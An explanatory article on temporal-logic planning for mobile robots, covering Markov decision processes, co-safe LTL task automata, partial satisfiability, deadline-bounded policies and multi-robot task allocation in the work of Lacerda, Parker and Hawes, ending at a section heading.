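# David Parker, Nick Hawes and Bruno Lacerda on temporal-logic planning for autonomous robots

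## How does a task written in logic become a plan for a robot?

In temporal-logic planning, a person writes a robot's task as a logical formula about the order of events, and a program works out the robot's behaviour from that formula and a model of the robot's surroundings. Office robots are a typical application. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *Mission Planning for Mobile Robots with Probabilistic Guarantees* lists jobs such as guiding visitors, checking that fire exits are clear and delivering items. Much of this work consists of visiting certain rooms, sometimes in a certain order. But moves between rooms sometimes fail. For example, if someone leaves a chair in the corridor, the robot may stop somewhere other than its destination. A fixed list of moves is then useless, so the program has to supply an instruction for every place where the robot might end up. Because the model contains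 the chance of each failure, the program can also compute how far the robot will travel on average, or how likely it is to finish. From 2014, David Parker, Nick Hawes and Bruno Lacerda built a planner of this kind, and they later ran it on robots for months at a time.

In 2014 all three worked at the University of Birmingham. Parker contributed PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. This software takes a model and a formal property and computes how likely the model is to satisfy the property, or how much of a resource, such as time, it will use on average. PRISM grew out of Parker's doctoral thesis and first came out in 2001, according to Parker's university page, *David Parker*. Hawes had led a Birmingham group on AI for robots since 2009, according to the University of Oxford's page *Nick Hawes*. Lacerda came from Lisbon in 2013, and Lacerda's home page, *Bruno Lacerda*, lists papers from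 2008 onwards on controlling robots with temporal logic. Hawes and Lacerda moved to Oxford in 2017 and Parker followed in 2022, though the Oxford Robotics Institute's page *Bruno Lacerda* now lists Lacerda among its alumni. Tech.eu's *Stateful Robotics secures $4.8M to advance long-term robot intelligence* (2026) lists all three and Kirsty Lloyd-Jukes as founders of a robotics company.

### A model of moves that can fail

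The model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and, for each action, the probability of ending in each possible state. For the office robot, the states are places. Lacerda, Parker and Hawes set out the method in a 2014 conference paper, *Optimal and Dynamic Planning for Markov Decision Processes with Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, and tried it on a wheeled robot in a public area of Birmingham's computer science building. Their map has a node for each of 20 robot positions and an edge for each move the robot can attempt. From node v13, the action "go to v11" ends at v11 with probability 0.85, at v12 with probability 0.10 and at v14 with probability 0.05. Each action also has a cost, here the straight-line distance between the nodes.

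A policy is a rule that gives the robot's next action in every situation. In the simplest case, it specifies one move from each node of the map. Formal-methods papers call a policy a "strategy" and the automatic computation of one "strategy synthesis". Once a policy fixes the actions, only chance affects what happens, so the task has a definite expected cost, which is the average cost of all possible runs, weighted by their probabilities. For example, the expected cost of reaching v11 is the average distance the robot travels to get there, including detours after failed moves.

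In an earlier workshop paper, *Optimal Motion Planning for Markov Decision Processes with Co-Safe Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, Lacerda, Parker and Hawes considered how to represent a failed move. In one example, the robot succeeds in moving from v1 to v2 nine times in ten, taking 2 units of time. A failed attempt takes 3 units and leaves the robot back at v1 with probability 0.8, or at v6 with probability 0.2. In an MDP, the chance of success depends only on the current state and action, so a robot back at v1 would face the same 90% chance however often it had just failed. The plan with the shortest expected time might then be to drive at a blocked passage again and again. The workshop paper therefore adds a second copy of v1 for a robot that has just returned from a failure, and removes the failed move from the actions available there.

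### The task as a formula

The model doesn't specify the robot's task. Designers usually add it by attaching numerical rewards to states and actions, and the program looks for the policy that collects the largest total. Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots*, call the translation of a goal into such numbers "cumbersome and error-prone". They also object to discounting, a commonly used method that shrinks later rewards or costs by a constant factor per step so that the total stays finite. If the cost is time, the discounted total no longer corresponds to a real duration. With a factor of 0.95, a minute that the robot spends ten steps from now counts as about 36 seconds. Naming a set of goal states and minimising the undiscounted cost of reaching them avoids both problems, but a set of goal states cannot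 express "first the post room, then the office", or "keep out of the lobby on the way".

Linear temporal logic (LTL) can. Its smallest parts are atomic propositions, statements that are true or false in each state. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) gives "The robot is in the lab" as an example. On the Birmingham map the proposition v3 is true exactly when the robot is at node v3. As the robot moves, different propositions become true, and an LTL formula is a condition on the resulting sequence. Besides the ordinary "and" (∧) and "not" (¬), the planner uses three temporal operators:

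- X, "next": X v11 holds if the robot is at v11 after its next move.
- U, "until": ¬v8 U v0 holds if the robot reaches v0 at some point and stays off v8 until then.
- F, "eventually": F v3 holds if the robot is at v3 now or at some later time.

These combine freely. F v3 ∧ F v18 means that the robot must visit v3 and v18, in either order. F(v9 ∧ F v14) means that it must visit v9 and then visit v14 afterwards. The second formula still allows the robot to pass through v14 on its way to v9, provided that it returns to v14 later. The workshop paper calls this a "soft" ordering. A "hard" ordering, which forbids the robot to visit v14 before v9, is written (¬v14 U v9) ∧ F v14. A designer can therefore get a formula wrong, as with a reward, but a formula is a definite statement that a colleague can read and dispute.

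LTL formulas describe infinite sequences, but a robot's errand should end, so the planner uses formulas that a finite run can satisfy. A good prefix is a finite beginning of a run that guarantees the formula is true, whatever happens afterwards. For example, once the robot has been to v3 and v18, F v3 ∧ F v18 stays true whatever it does later, so the run up to that moment is a good prefix. "Never enter v8" has no good prefix, since the robot might still enter v8 later, and neither does "patrol the building forever". A formula is co-safe if every run that satisfies it has a good prefix. Any formula whose only temporal operators are X, U and F, and which applies "not" only to atomic propositions, is co-safe, and the planner accepts only formulas of that form. This restriction makes the cost of a task well defined, because the program can add up costs until the shortest good prefix is complete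 and then stop.

### From formula to policy

The program first translates the formula into a task automaton, a finite state machine that records how much of the task is done. For F v3 ∧ F v18 it has four states: neither node visited, only v3 visited, only v18 visited, and both visited. After each move, the automaton changes state according to which propositions are true at the robot's new position. It never leaves its accepting state, "both visited", because no later event can undo a good prefix. The workshop version used a Rabin automaton, a more general machine that can accept or reject infinite behaviours. Co-safe formulas need only the simpler finite kind, which the 2014 conference paper uses.

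Next the program combines the automaton with the MDP. Each state of the resulting product MDP is a pair (s, q), where s is the robot's position and q is the state of the automaton. The actions, costs and probabilities carry over from the map. If "go to v11" leads from v13 to v12 with probability 0.10, it leads from (v13, q) to (v12, q′) with the same probability, where q′ is the state that the automaton enters from q when the robot arrives at v12. With 20 nodes and four automaton states there can be at most 80 pairs. Lacerda and colleagues report 75, because the program leaves out pairs that the robot cannot reach. Four of the missing five are impossible because they place the robot at v3 or v18 while q marks that node as unvisited. The fifth is presumably unreachable because of the map's layout.

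On the original map, whether the robot has finished depends on everywhere it has been, but in the product it depends only on the robot's current pair. The robot has finished when the second part of that pair is accepting. The lowest expected cost of satisfying the formula on the map therefore equals the lowest expected cost of reaching an accepting pair in the product, which standard algorithms can compute.

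One of them is value iteration. Write V(s, q) for the lowest expected cost of finishing from the pair (s, q). It is zero for accepting pairs, and for all others it satisfies

V(s, q) = min over actions a of [ c(s, a) + Σ δ(s, a, s′) · V(s′, q′) ]

where c(s, a) is the cost of the action, δ(s, a, s′) is the probability that it ends at s′, and the sum runs over all possible s′. Suppose, with invented figures, that the move from v13 to v11 costs 3 metres and that the remaining distance is 10 metres from v11, 14 from v12 and 30 from v14. Then "go to v11" has an expected cost of 3 + 0.85 × 10 + 0.10 × 14 + 0.05 × 30 = 14.4 metres. The program compares this with the other actions available at v13 and keeps the smallest figure. It starts from rough values and repeats the update for every pair until the numbers settle. The best action in each pair is then the policy.

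That policy needs no memory in the product, since the pair of map node and automaton state contains everything relevant. On the map alone, the robot's next move from a node can depend on where it has already been. At a corridor node between v3 and v18, for example, the policy may send the robot towards v3 until it has visited v3, and towards v18 afterwards. The automaton state determines which direction applies.

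The workshop paper shows in simulation that failure probabilities can change the plan. The robot's task is to visit either v25 or v28. When every move has a cost of 1 and never fails, the robot heads for the nearer one. Lacerda and colleagues then multiply the cost of moves between two rows of the map by ten, and give the move from v13 to v17 a 10% chance of leaving the robot at v18 instead, at an extra cost of 10. The robot still attempts that move on its way to v25, but if it ends up at v18, it goes to v28, which has a lower cost from there. The policy already includes this change of destination, so no new computation is needed. With a 50% chance of failure and a recovery cost of 55, the policy avoids the move.

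### New tasks in mid-execution

People give an office robot new errands while it is still busy with old ones. The 2014 method adds the new tasks while keeping the record of what the robot has already done. When a new formula arrives, the program takes the current product MDP, sets the robot's present position and progress as the starting point, and combines it with the automaton for the new task. Each state then consists of a position and one automaton state per task. The goal is any state in which all the automata accept, and value iteration finds the most efficient way there. Finished tasks add no further combinations of states, because their automata can no longer leave the accepting state and the program builds only the states the robot can still reach.

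Lacerda and colleagues describe one run of the Birmingham robot. It started at v0 with the task of visiting v3 and v18, and drove to v3 first. On the way to v18, just as it was leaving v9 for v11, the researchers asked it to visit v9 and then v14, so it turned back to v9 and went on to v14. There it received a third task, to reach v0 while avoiding v8. Since v18 was closer, the robot went there first. On the way from v18 to v0, an obstacle interfered with the move from v13 to v11, and the robot ended up at v12. The policy already specified going from v12 to v10, so the robot continued without replanning, avoided v8 and reached v0.

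The sizes of the models and the time needed to compute each new policy, on a quad-core machine of the period, were as follows.

| Task added | States | Transitions | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (map only) | 20 | 56 | – |
| Visit v3 and v18 | 75 | 215 | 0.05 |
| Visit v9, then v14 | 110 | 314 | 0.06 |
| Reach v0, avoiding v8 | 110 | 316 | 0.06 |
| All three at the start | 394 | 1160 | 0.29 |

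When the second task arrived, the robot had already visited v3, so the only thing left to track from the first task was whether it had been to v18. The new task has three stages, so there are at most 20 × 2 × 3 = 120 states, of which 110 are reachable. A program given all three tasks at the start has to allow for every combination of progress on them, which explains the 394.

The smaller model solves a different problem, though, because each policy is optimal only for the tasks known at the time. A robot that had known of the second task a moment earlier would not have needed to drive back to v9. Planning in fractions of a second on a 20-node map is also weak evidence about larger jobs. Visiting n rooms in any order takes an automaton with 2ⁿ states, so ten rooms on the same map mean up to 20,480 product states. As the workshop paper notes, such formulas include the travelling salesman problem,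 the hard problem of finding the shortest round of visits. The run illustrates the method working on a real robot but is not a trial, and learning the failure probabilities from the robot's own data was left to future work.

### Earlier work and a strong assumption

Researchers were already using LTL to plan for MDPs before 2014. Ding, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints*, tackled tasks that never end, such as repeatedly gathering and uploading data. In their method, the designer picks an "optimizing proposition" that must come true infinitely often, such as "the robot is at an upload point", and the program minimises the average cost between one occurrence and the next. This suits surveillance but is a poor fit for tasks that end, and the workshop paper calls the optimizing proposition "somewhat artificial". Ulusoy, Wongpiromsarn and Belta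 planned for co-safe formulas in 2012, but they maximised the probability of success and ignored the cost of actions. The Birmingham group combined finite tasks with a total cost that is meaningful to the user, and added replanning. Others are still working on the problem, and *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) cites the 2014 paper ("sc-LTL" stands for the co-safe fragment).

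The 2014 method also assumes that the tasks do not contradict one another and that some policy will finish them with probability one. The first condition is easy to check, because the program finds no policy if the tasks conflict. The second is more serious, though it allows individual moves to fail as long as the robot always finishes eventually. It is needed because a run that never satisfies the formula has infinite cost. If every policy has even a one-in-a-thousand chance of never finishing, every policy has an infinite expected cost and the program cannot rank them. Ding and colleagues make the second assumption about their endless tasks too, but it will often be false in a building where people lock their office doors.

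## What should the robot do when the task may be impossible?

A robot that has to check every office in a building can't complete the task if one of them is locked. Since a door may be locked on any day, no policy is certain to finish, so every policy has infinite expected cost and the 2014 planner can't be used. A planner that maximises only the probability of success works, but only until the robot finds a locked door. Every action then has zero probability of success, so the robot stops, whereas a person would go on to check the other offices.

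Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, in *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, proposed a solution in 2015. Lacerda and colleagues revised it in their 2019 journal paper and added proofs, noting that the problem had come up when they ran the 2014 method on robots in real buildings. Their planner has three objectives, in strict order of priority:

1. Maximise the probability of completing the task.
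2. If the task becomes impossible, get as close to completing it as possible.
3. Minimise the expected cost of doing so.

A lower objective only decides between policies that are equally good on everything above it.

The order matters because a planner that optimises only progress or only cost can choose badly. In an invented example, one route always gets the robot into two of three offices but never the third, while another gets it into all three half the time and into none otherwise. The first route averages 2 offices and the second 1.5, so a planner that maximises progress picks the first, on which the robot can never complete the task.

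Minimizing cost alone is worse, because the lowest-cost policy may be to make the task impossible at once, for example by driving into a forbidden area next to the starting point. This can happen because the planner has to stop counting cost once no more progress is possible, to keep the expected cost finite. If the planner ranks cost last, it rejects such a policy for its lower probability of success.

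### Measuring progress

"As close as possible" needs a number. Lacerda and colleagues take it from the task automaton. They give each automaton state q a distance to acceptance, d(q). It is zero for the accepting state, and for any other state from which the automaton can still reach acceptance it is

d(q) = min over next states q′ of [ d(q′) + log₂( 2^|AP| / |δ(q, q′)| ) ]

Here |AP| is the number of atomic propositions in the formula, so 2^|AP| is the number of combinations of true and false propositions that the robot could meet. |δ(q, q′)| is the number of those combinations that take the automaton from q to q′. The logarithm measures the difficulty of the step, assuming that a step is easier if more combinations cause it. Its value is zero if every combination causes the step, and |AP| if only one does.

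The example task in the 2019 paper is to reach b and c while avoiding a until both have been reached, written (¬a U b) ∧ (¬a U c). Three propositions give eight combinations. Once the robot has visited b, the four combinations in which c is true complete the task, so the distance is log₂(8/4) = 1. At the start, the two combinations in which b and c are both true complete the task in one step, which gives log₂(8/2) = 2. Visiting b first gives log₂(8/1) + 1 = 4, because only one combination corresponds to a visit to b alone. The distance from the start is the smaller value, 2.

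A robot cannot be at two nodes at once, so it will never take the one-step route that produces this distance of 2. The value is still sensible because, for tasks of this form, the distance equals the number of visits left, so each visit reduces it by 1. Counting automaton steps without the logarithm would put both the start and the half-finished state at distance 1, and the robot would get no credit for a single visit.

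Progression is the reduction in distance when the automaton moves from q to q′. It is never negative, and it is zero whenever the automaton could later return from q′ to q. Otherwise a robot could collect unlimited progress by repeating a loop.

If the robot enters *a* too early, the automaton goes into a dead state from which it can never accept. The formula sets the distance there to |AP| · |Q| = 3 × 5 = 15, where |Q| is the number of automaton states. The paper gives 40, which may come from multiplying the five states by the eight combinations. The discrepancy does not affect the policy, because entering the dead state earns no progression under either value and the automaton never leaves it.

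The 2015 version used 1/|δ(q, q′)| as the difficulty of a step, which gives the same task different distances:

| Progress so far | Combinations that complete the task at once | Distance, 2019 | Distance, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither b nor c visited | 2 of 8 | 2 | 0.5 |
| One of them visited | 4 of 8 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Both visited | – | 0 | 0 |
| a entered too early | 0 of 8 | 15 | 5 |

Lacerda and colleagues call the 2015 and 2019 progression measures qualitatively equivalent because both put the states in the same order. But the planner maximises expected progression, so the sizes of the values matter too. In a task with three offices and one forbidden node, the 2015 formula gives 0.25 for the first visit and 0.125 for each of the other two. Suppose one office is locked, and the robot can either visit one of the others for certain or take a 60% chance of visiting both and a 40% chance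 of visiting neither. The certain visit scores higher under the 2015 measure, by 0.25 to 0.225, but the gamble scores higher under the 2019 measure, by 1.2 to 1.

A similar distance that other researchers had defined on the product MDP, rather than the automaton, does not work here. Once a door on the robot's list is closed, no path in the product leads to acceptance, so every state the robot can still reach is infinitely far from the goal. The automaton contains no information about doors, so it still places "two offices visited" closer to completion than "one office visited", which gives the robot a reason to continue.

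### Computing the policy

The program attaches the progression values to the product MDP as rewards and then prunes the MDP. It marks every state in which some action has a positive expected progression, then works backwards to mark every state from which the robot might reach one of these. It keeps the marked states and their immediate successors. An unmarked successor becomes a terminal state, in which either the task is complete or the robot can do no more towards it, for example because it has visited two offices and found the third closed. The run ends there and costs stop accumulating, so a locked door no longer makes the expected cost infinite.

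An adapted form of value iteration then handles the three objectives together. For each state it stores the probability of success, the expected progression still to come and the expected remaining cost. Suppose that three actions are available:

- Action A has success probability 0.80, progression 2.5 and a cost of 40 seconds.
- Action B has success probability 0.80, progression 2.6 and a cost of 90 seconds.
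- Action C has success probability 0.79, progression 2.9 and a cost of 10 seconds.

The program rejects C for its lower probability of success, then A for its lower progression, and chooses B. It would compare costs only if A and B also tied on progression.

Lacerda, Parker and Hawes introduced nested value iteration later in 2015, in *Nested Value Iteration for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*. Their first version had used PRISM's existing multi-objective tools to find, in turn, the highest probability of success, the highest progression among policies that achieve that probability, and the lowest cost among policies that achieve both. On a pruned product of 21,222 states, the first version took about nine minutes and nested value iteration took about ten seconds.

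### Three rooms and a fire exit

The 2019 paper tests the method on a simulated floor with six offices. The robot starts at node v3 and has to visit v1, v6 and v18 while avoiding v0, where it might block a fire exit. Each door is open with probability 0.9, and the robot can find out only by going to check. Every move is certain to succeed except the direct one from v3 to v4, which takes the robot to v0 with probability 0.2.

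The policy detours through v10 to avoid that move, so success depends only on the three doors and has probability 0.9³ = 0.729. The direct move would reduce this to 0.8 × 0.729 = 0.583. When the robot finds a door closed, it goes on to the nearest office it has not yet visited. On these figures, it visits 2.7 offices on average. A robot that stops at the first closed door would visit 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 2.44. The difference comes entirely from failed runs, in which the robot visits about 1.9 offices on average instead of 0.9.

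The expected time is 17.27 seconds, but this figure mixes complete runs with incomplete ones. To separate them, the program removes every state from which success is impossible and multiplies each remaining transition probability by P(s′)/P(s), where P is the probability of success from a state. For example, P is 0.729 before the robot checks the first door and 0.81 once it has found it open. The adjusted probability of finding it open is 0.9 × 0.81 / 0.729 = 1, as it must be in a run that succeeds. The expected time given success is 18.27 seconds. The expected time given failure then follows from the overall average:

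17.27 = 0.729 × 18.27 + 0.271 × 14.58

Failed runs are shorter because the robot has fewer rooms to enter. The 2015 paper used different travel times for the same task, and the gap there is much wider, with successful runs averaging 13.8 minutes and failed runs 6.42. The overall average is 11.8 minutes, so a scheduler that reserved that much time would usually reserve too little.

The 0.729 also depends on the model's assumption that a door the robot finds closed stays closed for the rest of the task. The policy therefore never includes a second attempt, though a robot that came back later could do better if the occupant had only gone out for coffee.

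### When breaking a rule would be better

The progression method never gives up one part of a task to save another. In *This Time the Robot Settles for a Cost* (2015), Lahijanian, Almagor and colleagues give an example in which this would be the wrong choice. A user tells a robot to stay off the carpets until it reaches a pair of slippers, but the robot cannot reach the slippers without crossing a carpet. Their method, weighted skipping, lets the user set a penalty for ignoring each proposition. With a penalty of 1 for the carpet and 10 for the slippers, the robot crosses one carpet and fetches the slippers. Under the progression method, stepping on the carpet puts the automaton into its dead state and earns nothing, so the robot stays where it is. Similarly, if the office robot strays into v0 with rooms still to visit, it can earn nothing for visiting them, so it stops.

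Lacerda and colleagues adapted weighted skipping to MDPs and compared the two methods. On the three-room task they produced the same policy, but skipping needs a much larger model because it has to represent every combination of propositions that the robot might ignore at each step. With three rooms to visit, the skipping program ran out of memory while building the model for a floor of eight rooms, whereas the progression method could still solve the task on a floor of ten. On the six-room floor, the skipping program ran out of memory when the robot had five rooms to visit. Lacerda and colleagues wrote both programs and admit that their construction of the skipping model is slow, but that doesn't explain the model's size, which had already reached 17 million states and transitions with four rooms to visit. The progression method's model also grows with the number of rooms. Every extra room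 can triple the number of states, because each door can be unknown, open or closed.

In *Specification Revision for Markov Decision Processes with Optimal Trade-off* (2016), Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska gave users finer control by letting them list which propositions may replace which others and set a penalty for each substitution. In their example, a household robot has to carry dishes to the kitchen without entering the bedroom. An object partly blocks the direct route, so the robot succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise breaks the dishes. If the user accepts a penalty of 1 for going through the bedroom, the robot is certain to succeed. The program computes the best trade-offs between the probability of success and the penalty, and the user picks one.

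Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska also object that the 2015 progression measure suits only "coverage" tasks, such as visiting several places in any order, and produces undesirable behaviour in others. The 2019 formula doesn't remove this problem. Suppose the task is to visit v9 and then v14, and v9 is locked. The automaton cannot leave its first state, so driving to v14 adds no progression and the robot does nothing. This is right if the robot was going to collect a parcel at v9 and deliver it to v14, but wrong if it was inspecting both rooms. The task's formula is the same in both cases, so no measure that uses only that formula can distinguish them. For the same reason, the measure gives a server room and a broom cupboard equal value. The user has to supply the missing information, but the progression method has no input for it.

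### Is a fixed order of priorities right?

Putting success first means that any increase in its probability, however small, justifies any delay. The robot would take an hour-long detour even if the direct move from v3 to v4 led to the fire exit only once in a million attempts. In 2013, Ding, Pinto and Surana proposed that the designer set a minimum probability of success and the program find the most efficient policy that meets it. Lacerda and colleagues object that the designer must choose this number in advance and that the approach doesn't address partly completed tasks. They also point out that a designer can easily put progress above success in their own method. The robot would then accept any drop in the probability of success for even a small gain in progress.

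Some requirements don't fit a strict order. Zetong Xuan and Yu Wang, in *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, study problems with two co-safe formulas. They maximise the probability of satisfying one, the main task, while satisfying the other, the side task, with at least a required probability. In their smallest example, the side task must succeed with probability at least 0.9, and the robot starts in one of two situations with equal probability. In one, it can complete both tasks if it does the side task first, which may take many attempts. In the other, it can complete only one of the two.

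The best policy needs memory, because in the first situation the robot must keep track of whether it has already done the side task. It also needs randomness, because in the second situation the robot should choose the side task with probability 0.8 and the main task with probability 0.2. The side task then succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and the main task with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. A strict order allows only the two extremes, in which the task placed first succeeds with probability 1 and the other with probability 0.5.

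The approach of Lacerda and colleagues can handle the memory. Xuan and Wang prove that if the program combines the MDP and the automata of both formulas into a product, the best action, or the best mix of actions, depends only on the product's current state. Randomness does make a difference, because nested value iteration always returns a policy with one fixed action per state. Such a policy is enough for its own problem, where each objective is held at its best possible value before the next one counts, but not when the user asks for a value of 0.9 and the best possible value is 1.

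Required probabilities also have a drawback, because the user may ask for more than the robot can achieve. Xuan and Wang also test their method on a small grid where the robot risks getting stuck on the way to either goal. If the user requires a probability above 0.64 for the side task, no policy can meet the requirement, whereas a strict order would still produce a policy.

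## Can the method handle deadlines and teams of robots?

The expected times in the earlier methods are averages, so a user cannot tell from them how likely the robot is to finish by a deadline. Suppose a robot has two routes to a meeting. The entrance hall takes 15 seconds four times in five, and 90 seconds when it is crowded. A back corridor always takes 35 seconds. The hall has the lower average, 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 90 = 30 seconds, so a planner that minimises expected time always picks it. But if the meeting starts in 40 seconds, the robot will be late one time in five through the hall and never through the corridor. If it starts in 20 seconds, the robot can arrive on time only through the hall. The right choice depends on how much time is left, which the states of the earlier models do not record.

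The corridor is invented, but the figures for the hall come from the care-home example in *Multi-Objective Policy Generation for Mobile Robots Under Probabilistic Time-Bounded Guarantees*. Lacerda, Parker and Hawes extended the method to deadlines in that 2017 paper.

### Water for the staff, videos for the patients

The care home in the example has 21 locations, including a kitchen, staff offices and patients' rooms. The robot has one hard task, with a deadline of 20 to 30 minutes. It must ask the people in three offices whether they want water, bring a bottle to everyone who does, and finish holding no bottles. Each person says yes with probability 0.8. The robot can carry only two bottles, so about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51) it has to fetch water twice. It also has optional soft goals. In four rooms it can stop to show the lunch menu or a video, and the first visit to each room earns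 10 points.

The hard task is a co-safe formula. For a single office it reads

F(empty ∧ asked ∧ (¬wants ∨ F delivered))

The last part means "if the person wants water, the robot eventually delivers it". The second F makes the formula weaker than the task as worded. A robot that asks its question with empty hands already satisfies "empty", and may then deliver the water and finish with a spare bottle. This hardly matters here, since fetching a spare bottle wastes time, but the program computes the probability of satisfying the formula rather than of completing the task as worded.

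Lacerda and colleagues give each outcome of an action a short list of possible durations, such as the 15 and 90 seconds for the hall, with a probability for each. They wrote these lists by hand, and suggest that a real robot could learn them by grouping its recorded travel times into a few classes.

The program can solve the problem exactly by adding the elapsed seconds to every state. A state then holds the robot's situation, its progress on the task and the time, so a policy can give different actions at different times. But the care-home model then grows to between 10 and 21 million states and takes over an hour to solve.

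### Pruning before adding the clock

Pursuing soft goals raises the expected score but takes time from the hard task, which can lower the probability of finishing it by the deadline. The program therefore computes a Pareto front, the set of policies for which raising either the probability or the expected score would lower the other. For example, a policy with probability 0.90 and an expected score of 25 points is not on the front if another policy achieves 0.90 and 30 points.

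To avoid building the huge model, Lacerda and colleagues work in two stages. The first leaves out the clock and computes the front for two simpler aims, a low expected time and a high score. If the program stopped counting time at the last delivery of water, the robot could visit all the patients afterwards without adding to its time. The model therefore includes a "stop" action, which takes no time and after which soft goals earn nothing. The program counts time until the robot has both finished the hard task and stopped. In one version of the example, the front consists of six policies and the random mixtures between them.

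The second stage keeps only the actions that at least one of those policies uses, then adds the clock and computes the front for the original two aims. The final policy can choose among these actions according to the time. In the same room and with the same deliveries still to make, the robot might show a video if it is early and drive on if it is late.

Pruning removes choices but leaves the possible outcomes of each remaining choice unchanged. A probability computed for a policy in the pruned model is therefore also correct in the full one. What the user may lose is a better policy that relied on a deleted action. Lacerda and colleagues measured this loss by comparing the best expected scores in the two models when the robot must finish on time with probability at least 0.99:

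| Rooms with soft goals | Deadline | States, full / pruned | Minutes to solve, full / two stages | Share of best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two offices, two patients' rooms | 1200 s | 10.5m / 0.35m | 67 / 25 | 0.864 |
| | 1800 s | 20.4m / 0.72m | 70 / 36 | 0.984 |
| Four offices | 1200 s | 11.5m / 0.19m | 62 / 18 | 0.860 |
| | 1800 s | 21.4m / 0.40m | 64 / 22 | 0.996 |
| Four patients' rooms | 1200 s | 9.8m / 0.11m | 65 / 14 | 0.730 |
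| | 1800 s | 19.7m / 0.23m | 67 / 19 | 0.980 |

The loss is greatest when the deadline is tight and the soft goals are far from the offices. This is probably because the first stage uses only average times, so it can delete an action that is slow on average but worthwhile when the robot is ahead of schedule.

The threshold of 0.99 departs from the strict priorities of 2015, under which the robot would skip every soft goal as long as any risk of lateness remained. Lacerda and colleagues accept a slightly lower probability of finishing on time because they found that doing so greatly increases the score. They define the threshold in the text as 99% of the highest achievable probability but use a flat 0.99 in their results. The two are the same only if the robot can be certain of finishing on time.

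Solving the model still takes about as long as the errand. The program can do this work in advance, and once it has the front, it can produce a policy for a different threshold almost immediately. But if the task or the durations change, it has to start again. The first stage also brings back the old assumption that the robot can finish the hard task with probability one if it has unlimited time, so a locked office is again a problem. Lacerda and colleagues left that problem to future work and did not try the method on a robot.

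### How a team multiplies the states

On a map with 100 locations, one robot has 100 possible positions, two robots have 100² = 10,000 combinations, and three have a million. Each errand to a single location doubles the number, because the errand is either done or not done. Three robots with three errands therefore have 100³ × 2³ = 8 million states, and four robots with four errands have 1.6 billion. The number of choices also grows. If each robot can make four moves, a team of three has 64 joint moves. In *A Framework for Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning under Uncertainty*, Faruq, Lacerda and colleagues (2024) report that they could solve the case with three robots, but that larger cases quickly become infeasible.

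The usual remedy is to allocate the tasks first and then let each robot plan alone. The allocation then relies on rough estimates, and may send a robot through a passage where it often breaks down, even though another robot has a safe route. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning Under Uncertainty* (2018), by Fatma Faruq with Lacerda, Hawes and Parker, combines the two steps. It adapts a method that Schillinger, Bürger and Dimarogonas devised for robots whose actions never fail.

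Their program plans for the robots one after another in a single "team MDP", which contains a copy of the map for each robot, combined with the automata for all the tasks. It begins with robot 1. Before robot 1 starts a task, or just after it finishes one, the policy can give it another task or make a "switch transition" to robot 2. Robot 2 begins at its own starting position and takes over the remaining tasks, because the automata stay in the states robot 1 left them in. The same computation allocates the tasks and plans the routes, since each task belongs to the robot that completes it in the policy. An extra robot adds one more copy of the map to the team MDP, whereas it would multiply the number of states in the joint model.

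The program plans for the robots in sequence, but they work at the same time. This is valid only if the tasks are independent, meaning that each task needs only one robot and the outcome of one task never violates another. "Collect a parcel at v9, then take it to v14" is acceptable as a single task, but the program cannot split it between robots. The program also ignores collisions. Under these conditions, the order of work does not matter. If robot 1 completes its share with probability 0.9 and robot 2 with probability 0.95, the team completes everything with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, whether they work in turn or in parallel.

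Faruq and colleagues also restrict their models to those in which an action either succeeds or disables the robot for good. Otherwise, in the sequential model, robot 2's share of the tasks could depend on how robot 1's moves turned out, but real robots set off together, before anyone knows the outcomes. The restriction excludes the 2014 map, on which a robot heading for v11 might end up at v12 or v14.

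The tasks are co-safe formulas, and a separate safe formula specifies what no robot may ever do. The safe formula uses the operator G ("always"), so G ¬v8 means "never enter v8". Such a formula has no good prefix, so it cannot be a task, but a finite run can violate it. The program looks for a policy that brings every task automaton to acceptance without the safety automaton ever recording a violation.

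### When a robot breaks down

If a robot fails, the others should take over its tasks, and the best way to do this depends on where they are at the time. The sequential model doesn't contain this information. The program therefore builds a joint model, but only of the situations that can arise under the policy it has already computed, which are usually a small fraction of the total. It finds the situations in which a robot has failed, takes the most probable one, and solves a new team MDP that starts from the robots' current positions. It adds the result to the joint policy and moves on to the next most probable failure. A user can stop the program at any time and still have a plan for the most likely failures.

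Suppose two robots have one errand each, and every attempt at an errand has a 10% chance of disabling the robot. Without reallocation, the team completes both errands with probability 0.9² = 0.81. If the surviving robot can take over the other's errand, the team can also succeed when either robot fails, each case having probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081, and the total rises to 0.972. The guarantee in the 2018 paper is likewise the probability that the team completes all its tasks without breaking the safety rule. If the user stops the program early, the figure is too low, because the program treats any robot failure it has not yet planned for as a failure of the mission.

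Faruq and colleagues tested the program on a simulated map with 30 locations, of which five could disable a robot. For two robots, they compared it with value iteration on the full joint model:

| Tasks | States, team MDP | States, joint model | Seconds, team MDP with reallocation | Seconds, joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 480 | 7,200 | 0.09 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 1,920 | 28,800 | 0.12 | 11.96 |
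| 7 | 7,680 | 115,200 | 0.51 | 195.55 |
| 9 | 30,720 | 460,800 | 4.40 | 3,218.47 |

Both methods reached the same probability of success, though in general the faster one may miss the best plan. By construction, with two robots and nine tasks, the team MDP has 2 × 30 × 2⁹ states and the joint model has 30² × 2⁹. With eight robots, they would have about 123,000 and 3 × 10¹⁴ states. The method removes the exponential growth with the number of robots, but not with the number of tasks, because the factor 2⁹ appears in both models. In tests with four and eight robots, computation time also grew exponentially with the number of tasks.

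### From all the tasks to as many as possible

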